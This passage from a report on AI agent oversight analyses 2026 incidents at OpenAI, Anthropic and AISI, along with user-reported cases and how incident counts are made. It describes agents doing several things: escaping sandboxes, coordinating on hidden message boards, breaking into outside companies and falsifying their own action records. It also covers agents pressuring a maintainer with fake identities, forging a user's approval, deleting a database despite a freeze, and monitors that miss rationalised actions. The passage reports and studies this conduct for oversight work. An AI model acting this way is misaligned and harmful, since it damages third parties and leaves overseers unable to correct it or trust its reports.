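Delegation has gone further at the companies that build the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. One researcher might have four or more agents running at once.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the agents' ability may not have grown as fast as these rates.

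These percentages measure success, so they don't show how carefully anyone checked the results. At a 46% success rate, more than half of the tasks still fail or need help, and someone has to identify which ones. OpenAI used an AI classifier to do this for the success rates it published in September. The company also found that people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so researchers were still steering much of the harder work.

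The kind of task also matters. Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is a form of oversight, but it requires the long, dull watching that Bainbridge thought people do badly, so handing it to agents may be an improvement. People then have to notice when the monitoring agent fails, though, and Bainbridge had already asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working.

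### When it makes sense to check less

An obvious objection to all these measures is that people ought to check less as agents become more reliable. Nobody redoes a calculator's sums by hand. A check is worthwhile only if

p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that an action is seriously faulty, d the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, H the harm prevented by catching it, and c the cost of checking. Suppose a check costs $1, reviewers catch half the faults, and each fault does $500 of damage. At one fault per 100 actions, a check saves $2.50 on average and is worth doing. At one per 1,000 it saves 25 cents, and people are right to stop.

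They are right only if the harm from a fault stays the same. Suppose they respond to the better record by giving the agent access to the live customer database, where a fault costs $50,000. Each check now saves $25, so they should check more than before, even though the agent is ten times as reliable. Anthropic makes a similar exception when it recommends auto mode, advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

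People also need to know p, and they learn it largely by checking. By the earlier 3/n rule, showing that the fault rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks that find no faults. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, it takes about 22,000. An organisation that checks nothing will also record no faults, and may take this as proof that checking was unnecessary.

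The objection therefore holds only if the expected harm per action, p × H, has fallen and people keep measuring it by carefully examining a random sample of actions, which also gives them practice at oversight. Competition may push companies to reduce oversight further than these conditions justify, as in gradual disempowerment.

### Who finds the faults, and whether the stop works

If customers, victims or other companies keep finding an organisation's faults before it does, its own oversight is probably weak. The share found by outsiders is hard to interpret alone, because it also rises when more outsiders look. The overlap between what staff and outsiders find is more useful. Suppose staff find 40 faults in a year and outsiders independently find ten, four of which staff already knew about. Staff then seem to catch about 40% of faults, which suggests a total of around 100, with 54 still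 unknown to anyone. The estimate is rough, since outsiders mostly come across faults that affect them, but an organisation that counts only its own 40 cannot estimate how many it has missed. Slow detection matters too, and some of the 2026 incidents went unnoticed for months.

Noticing a fault helps little unless people can stop it. Bainbridge argued that failures which unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. For slower failures, operators can gain time with well-practised responses, which they need to drill often on a realistic simulator. Drills can't cover unknown faults, so operators should also practise general strategies. She concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they hardly ever have to step in.

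Developers who revert changes every week know that they can undo code, but a database backup that nobody has tried to restore offers much less assurance. A proper drill would record how long the last agent takes to halt after the order to stop, and how much of the earlier state people can recover.

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. People were able and willing to stop the work, but they did so only after the damage had occurred.

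In August, OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction, limiting experiments with its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Even when a stop order works on one system, people may have almost as much AI activity to oversee as before.

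## The 2026 incidents in tests and internal use

OpenAI shut down part of its research systems on 20 July 2026. By then, its agents had been leaving one another messages for more than two months, and some of its staff had seen them do it. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that agents being tested had acted against real people and companies. In each case, the agents were taking tests of hacking skill with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The published accounts are detailed enough to work out what appeared first, who saw it, and how long it took anyone to understand it.

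### From a note to a break-in at OpenAI

The first signs came from training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, it reasoned that an agent working elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in a store of software packages that the agents shared. It thought a reply was unlikely. But the next day other agents found notes like this and began to add their own, and they gradually came to use the store as a message board.

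Taken alone, the note was a weak warning sign. The agent asked for a missing file, using a login OpenAI had given it, and a harmless agent that was stuck might do the same. The note mattered mainly because OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation.

A much stronger sign followed within two weeks. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet from environments that OpenAI had meant to keep closed, partly by using tips from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

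On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. They also found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, perhaps because they expected to see hacking in a hacking test.

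Late on 4 July the package store crashed under the volume of the agents' activity. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator access, so they took the store offline, cancelled the agents' login details and rebuilt the store. The rebuild also accidentally wiped the message board, which the leaders of the response didn't know existed. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had set up a new board by another method and were back on the internet.

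The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests, 68 days after the first note.

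A person first saw the message board about 14 days into the 68-day period. An alert led responders to it 32 days later, and OpenAI acted on what the agents were doing 22 days after that. Somebody at the company had therefore seen part of the problem for roughly 54 of the 68 days. Better detectors would have helped at the start, but after late May the main thing OpenAI lacked was a rule about who had to be told and when to stop.

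OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, and they differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". OpenAI has since written a stricter rule, under which it expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it is a false alarm. The rule would probably have stopped the June run if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

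### Who alerted whom

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the break-in when the two companies made contact. According to the later technical report, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

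After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff searched files that the agents had stored on an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, and it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in, and OpenAI learned whose agents were responsible when the two companies compared evidence.

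By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. Some commentators say that OpenAI learned of its agents' role from the FBI, but OpenAI says it learned of it from its own alert.

That alert depended a good deal on luck. The agents triggered it through their activity inside OpenAI's systems, but according to the technical report, that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, the company might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the server.

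### The four patterns behind the behaviour

OpenAI identified four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model, to be persistent, and then gave it tasks that it could not solve legitimately however long it tried.

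Another internal OpenAI model showed similar persistence in a smaller case from the same period. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was working, in order to publish its results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had been told to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Earlier models had stopped trying when they met the same obstacle.

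The reward hacking in the Hugging Face incident was futile. Most of the agents had already worked out the correct string by cheating, but they had read that the test also checked how an agent obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the string would have passed. In many cases, agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after finding it.

Training may have encouraged some of this. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings in forbidden ways, and some earned a reward for it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during that run, so it did not reveal a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents.

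Agents also led one another to set aside their doubts. One recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." An objection in an agent's reasoning is encouraging, but someone still has to check what the agent did next.

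OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI was assessing a system it had already improved with hindsight, which makes this an easy test to pass. The alert on 27 June also shows that alerting the security team would not necessarily have prevented the breach.

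### What the outside investigators found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day as OpenAI's reports. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, some of which other agents divided up and passed on. Agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, so not every agent was trying only to finish its own task.

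In July, OpenAI said that the agents behind the attack were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues corrected this explanation after their investigation, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI moved partly towards this view in its August account.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on concealment. Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they believed the scoring program would read them. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had at some points made it look as if they had run a different command. These findings can both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate record. The falsification was small in scale,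 and OpenAI found little evidence that agents were trying to fool human reviewers. Still, anyone using transcripts to investigate an incident needs to know whether the agents have altered them.

The outside report has important limits, most of which the investigators state. It concentrates on 7 to 13 July and leaves out both the early signs in training and OpenAI's response to them, so the 68-day timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators say this took out nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they considered how their report might affect companies' willingness to invite investigators in future. Because the transcripts were so long, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they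 call "often-unreliable".

### Messages on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents left messages on a public German wiki as well as in the package store. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found 18,000 messages on the wiki, posted over six weeks under 3,700 names. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, exchanged test answers and discussed ways to get around their restrictions.

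By 19 June, the wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. This was eight days before the June alert at OpenAI and more than two months before the researchers published their findings on 4 September. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. The administrator may have thought the messages were ordinary spam.

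OpenAI has acknowledged the case, called it misalignment, and is now working on a framework for disclosing such incidents. The company had kept quiet about the case for weeks while it dealt with the Hugging Face incident, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. During those weeks, other website owners had less reason to check their own sites for the same problem.

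### The UK AI Security Institute's three days

AISI caught its incident much faster, about three days after the agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

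AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. An agent overreached in 10 of the runs, and AISI counted 19 separate overreaching actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and Sol had 35, so Mythos 5 overreached in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%.

A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The other five models did not overreach in any of their 44 runs, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

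That one agent's conduct was more worrying than the counts suggest. It invented identities to pressure a project's maintainer. When someone publicly questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also tried to get real people to run malicious code by sending them files. This agent tried to deceive people, whereas the agents at OpenAI mostly tried to deceive a scoring program.

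AISI cautioned that it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so no agent had to escape from anything. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or act against outside systems. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. That explains part of the behaviour, but in some other runs agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

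It found no resulting harm, largely because people were careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one of the files opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI detected the activity quickly, but nobody was watching the test as it ran, and the alert came from general monitoring that picked up unusual traffic. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for much longer.

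### What Anthropic found in its own records

Nobody noticed Anthropic's incidents while they were happening. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic suspended its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had detected anything.

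Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the test machines connected. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, and it carried on.
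- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package after deciding that the internet it could see was staged. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, before the site that hosted it removed it automatically.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic said in July that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but withdrew part of that judgement in a later, much longer assessment. Its researchers replayed sections of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because in most replays the model kept attacking.

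The company now says that its models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. It also regrets having relied on what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so less often, but still about 30% of the time.

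Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the events as not real. OpenAI's monitors did well in hindsight because its agents had written plainly that they were attacking an outside company. Monitors of this kind seem to work better when an agent states what it is doing than when it rationalises its actions. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did reliably catch these behaviours.

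The first search had also missed a January incident, the fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Staff found it in August in another set of tests with internet access, while gathering transcripts for an independent review by METR. The same outside partner had built all four tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. It reported no attempts by Claude to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence in any of the four incidents.

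As a result, Anthropic paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the company told reporters, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also found other faulty sandbox settings that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

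On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of these cases as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Haiku 4.5 is one of its smaller and older models, so this kind of overreach doesn't require exceptional ability.

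### The September reviews and OpenAI's second pause

By the autumn the companies were searching their records on a much larger scale. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of what a review picks up can turn out to be minor, so this figure is not a count of break-ins. Anthropic's large search, for example, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look and ended with four serious incidents. Still, a few people reading logs probably could not keep up with tens of thousands of incidents.

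By then, OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models for the second time in three months. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after the company disclosed a review of several incidents from the summer. In these incidents, agents searching US government websites did more than they were asked to. Some found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. Others took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

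TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. The timing also suggests the government incidents as a cause, but a few incidents from months earlier that involved public data would be an odd reason to stop training in late September, so the escape is the more convincing explanation. If the escape was the cause, OpenAI paused training less than a week later, responding much faster than it had in the summer.

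TechSpot also reports that the kill switch failed. If a software bug caused the failure, it was a maintenance problem that regular drills should catch, but if the model interfered with the switch, it would be one of the most serious warning signs in the record. The escape came after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its sandboxes. The company said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to have to pause again.

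### How long detection took

Meta also disclosed an incident that summer, in which a testing error gave one of its models internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that people were treating very different failures as one. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. He said the common factor was "that they weren't being monitored". This is true of live monitoring of the tests, but not of OpenAI's alert in June, when monitoring worked and people decided to let the agents continue.

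Each delay in the table runs from the first known sign to when somebody recognised the problem and acted on it, or as near to that as the published dates allow. The delays depend on what counts as a sign. OpenAI later found that an agent had written a stray file to the package store on 20 April. Its delay would be 90 days if counted from then, or eight days if counted from the first break-in at Hugging Face. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, so typical delays are probably longer than these.

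| Case | First known sign | Delay | Who detected it | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 12 May | 68 days | Hugging Face on its own servers; OpenAI's security monitoring on OpenAI's | Hugging Face had begun containing the break-in before OpenAI made the connection |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | By 19 June | Up to 11 weeks until outsiders made it public | The wiki's administrator, then outside researchers | The administrator deleted pages |
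| AISI's hacking challenge | 25 July | About 3 days | AISI's general security monitoring | A maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended all runs within an hour |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | A package site removed the malicious package, and one model stopped itself |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | About 7 months | Anthropic's staff, while gathering transcripts for METR | Nothing reported |
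| OpenAI's agents on US government websites | Summer | Weeks to months until disclosure on 25 September | OpenAI; Transluce for the attempted hack | The information was already public, and the attempted hack failed |

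## Incidents reported by ordinary users and how they are counted

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI eventually came to light partly because those organisations keep logs and pay people to read them. A home user whose agent deletes a folder usually has only a screenshot to post on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research centre, collects such posts in its Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds. News stories have cited the observatory's monthly totals, which are easy to misread, as evidence that AI systems are escaping their users' control.

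### How the observatory finds a case

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and applies it to posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

1. **Collection.** A program searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to scheming (such as "bypass") or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. It found 3,391,950.
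2. **Screening.** A cheap language model threw out posts that were clearly about something else, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones. This left 183,420, which the paper calls transcripts.
3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any text in its images, and gave it a score from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible the evidence was. At 5, a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than an ordinary error, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
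4. **Removing duplicates.** Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. A further review, with Claude's help, corrected some of the larger groups. For example, 112 posts about one agent that deleted a user's emails became a single incident. This left 698 incidents.

The observatory counts an incident as "scheming-related" if it shows either concealment or a goal that people did not intend, although scheming requires both. Most of the 698 incidents are therefore better described as overreach or misreporting than as loss of control.

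The total also depends heavily on the cutoff score of 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. If Claude had scored each incident one point lower, the count would have been about 182.

Shaffer Shane and his colleagues tested Claude on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70 and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is good, but 52 posts are far too few to reveal rare mistakes. These matter because only about one screened post in 205 scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 400 posts that deserved less, it would produce about 450 false reports, or half of the 895 posts that scored 5 or more.

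### Why the fivefold rise shrinks

In the first month the observatory counted 65 incidents, and in the last month 319, which is 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed screening rose from 31,159 to 53,449, or 1.7-fold. If people were simply talking more about the subject, incidents should have risen by about as much as posts. Dividing one by the other leaves the part that extra discussion doesn't explain:

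4.9 / 1.7 ≈ 2.9

In other words, incidents went from about 0.2% of screened posts to 0.6%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues showed that a rise this large is very unlikely to be a random fluctuation, but it still isn't a rise in how often agents misbehave. The count is roughly a product of four things:

incidents counted = uses of AI × chance of misbehaviour per use × chance that someone posts evidence × chance that the classifier accepts it

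Only the second of these is about the agents' propensity. Dividing by the number of posts partly corrects for changes in what people post, but does little to correct for changes in how much people use agents. The screened posts include many vague expressions of alarm and complaints about chatbots, and these can increase slowly while agent use grows quickly. OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several models built for long coding tasks followed. If agent sessions rose from 10 million to 29 million a month, the whole 2.9-fold rise could appear without any agent becoming less reliable.

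Nobody outside the companies knows the real usage figures. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Meta's Muse, a system for agents released in September, quickly passed four million users. An incident count that isn't adjusted for this growth can rise even if agents improve.

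The count will also rise if more users learn to attach screenshots, because Claude had instructions to give any post without a transcript a score of 0. Screenshots are easy to fake. A link to a shared chat is much harder to tamper with, but coding agents that run in a command line don't usually produce one. The scoring instructions penalise jokes, advertising and doubtful claims, which should catch only careless fakes.

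Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks because it consists of an AI system "admitting" to something after its user accused it. For example, one agent confessed to a "control bias" in its technical advice. A model that tends to agree with its user might confess to this even if it were false.

Other errors make the count too low. Professional programmers often can't publish their employers' code, and many people never look closely at what an agent did. Users who are successfully deceived have no reason to take a screenshot. Other victims may also not know there is anything to report. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that got its user into a morning gym class by removing another member from the waiting list, which the user had not asked it to do. The removed member probably would not have known why they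 lost the place.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and say they can't determine whether models are becoming more prone to scheming. They compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The comparison is fair. Such reports are a good way to learn that a side effect may exist, but a regulator can't tell how common it is without knowing how many people took the drug.

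### The counts after March

The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, an increase of 94%. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), which relays the centre's announcement of 28 August, reports that the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August. Some reports treat this total, the latest in the press coverage, as covering only 2026, but it may include the cases from late 2025.

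July's 306 incidents come to 9.9 a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. The count had fallen by about half since the winter, to 5.3 a day in June, so the near-doubling reported in headlines came from comparing July with an unusually quiet month.

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports a record that only narrowly exceeded the previous peak. The observatory counted 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, compared with a peak of 10.5 a day in March. The March rate would give 315 incidents over 30 days, and a difference of 23 between counts of this size could easily be chance.

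In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That news gave users more reason to check their own agents and post what they found. The announcement, as reported, gives no matching figure for the number of posts, so the calculation that reduced 4.9 to 2.9 can't be repeated for the summer.

The observatory also said a growing proportion of cases showed more severe deception. This proportion could be a better indicator than the total number of cases, because it doesn't automatically rise when more people use agents. Comparisons over time would still be valid only if the classifier and users' posting habits stayed the same.

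### A deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain English. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. But it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly told him that nobody could restore it.

Lemkin found out quickly because he was working with the agent at the time. He described the deletion on X and recovered the data, and Replit changed its product to keep the development database separate from the live one. The agent clearly overreached, since the instruction was explicit, but it is much harder to say why. Replit could fix the problem without knowing the cause, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it.

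The observatory counts a Replit deletion matching the details of this case twice, from posts in October and December 2025, both made months after the event. It also seems to count a second Replit case twice, in which the agent wiped a codebase. A few duplicates hardly affect a total of 698, but the monthly figures evidently reflect when somebody posted, which may be long after an agent misbehaved.

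### An attack on a maintainer

The only incident to score 8 happened in February 2026. An agent running on OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that named him and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice".

Shambaugh noticed the attack because he was its target, and he wrote his own account. The evidence is unusually good because the proposed change and the blog post were public, so readers don't have to rely on screenshots. The agent's owner later published its standing instructions, which did not tell it to attack anyone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the agent acted outside the owner's intentions. They are probably right, though the owner had an obvious interest in showing this, and instructions can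 encourage a combative manner without ordering an attack.

This is a strange case to put at the top of a list of scheming, because the attack was hardly covert. The agent attacked Shambaugh in public, under the persona it had used all along. The case is worrying because when a person with the authority to say no did so, the agent tried to make saying no harder. In July an agent in AISI's hacking test also pressured a maintainer, using invented identities, though neither maintainer gave in.

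### A forged approval

In another case, Claude was preparing to deploy a website and produced a message that read as if the user had written it: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy". It then deployed the site, deleting files in the process. When the user objected, Claude said the approval had come from the user.

This incident may have a mundane cause, though it looks like the most sinister of the three because the agent seems to have faked the user's approval, the one thing meant to restrain it. A language model processes a conversation as one long text in which markers show who is speaking. If the model continues past the end of its own turn, it may write the user's next message as well and then treat that message as genuine. If that happened here, Claude would have had no way to tell that the user hadn't approved, and its denial would have been an honest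 mistake.

A lack of refusals among forged user messages is weak evidence that a model faked approval deliberately. Users of Claude Code approve the great majority of permission requests, so a model that was merely predicting the user's reply would usually produce an approval too. Better evidence would be the model writing in its reasoning, before it produced the message, that it lacked permission.

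The July reports contain more cases like this. According to Sina, one agent inserted false user messages into a conversation, another imitated its user's writing style in an instruction to delete a source code directory, and a third forged an authorisation where a rule required human approval. Copying the user's style fits both explanations, since a good guess at someone's next message would sound like them. Several cases in one month at least suggest a recurring fault.

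If an approval is only text in the conversation, the agent can produce it, by accident or on purpose. In either case, the scaffold should record approvals somewhere the model can't write, and check that record before it runs the command.

None of these three caused lasting, large-scale damage. Some more damaging cases in the collection are weaker evidence of scheming, because misunderstanding explains them at least as well as a hidden goal does. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear a cache, wiped a user's entire D: drive, including years of photographs. An agent managing a cryptocurrency treasury gave tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. At Amazon's cloud business, a coding agent decided to delete and recreate an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

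### News databases and company surveys

Older incident databases rely mostly on the news. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database added 101 incidents, numbered 1153 to 1253, between August and October 2025. They ranged from deepfake scams to data leaks, and some had happened much earlier. A recent entry on the database's front page, number 1697, concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). These are real harms, but few involve an agent exceeding its instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database contained only a small fraction of their cases.

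Editors provide a check that posts on X lack, since a journalist has usually contacted somebody involved, but the database misses incidents that aren't newsworthy, such as a deleted folder. MIT uses a language model to sort the same entries by cause, and finds that the proportion attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This doesn't mean that AI systems became more reliable, because entries about systems that generate images, video and voices grew to about half of the total, which reduced the proportion of other kinds of incident.

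The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an automated monitor. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* counts the story about more than 300 cases in July as a single incident. Its AI-generated explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although the observatory had said that most cases did no significant harm. Coverage in March of chatbots disobeying instructions also became one entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). A system like this measures what the press writes about, and the monitor's own page, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, describes it as a monitor of media discourse. The page also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

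Unlike all of these, surveys have a known number of respondents. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) covers a survey that appears to come from Dataiku, which sells AI software to businesses. Vendors like this gain from customers' worries, and "gone rogue" could mean anything from a wiped server to a rude email.

Asking firms whether something has ever happened is also a problem, because the share that say yes can only go up over time. If each firm has a constant 5% chance each month of an agent going wrong, then after 15 months 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, of firms will say yes. A firm with one incident also counts the same as a firm with a hundred.

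### Who has to report, and how fast

In the three jurisdictions below, the main legal duties fall on developers of the most powerful models.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
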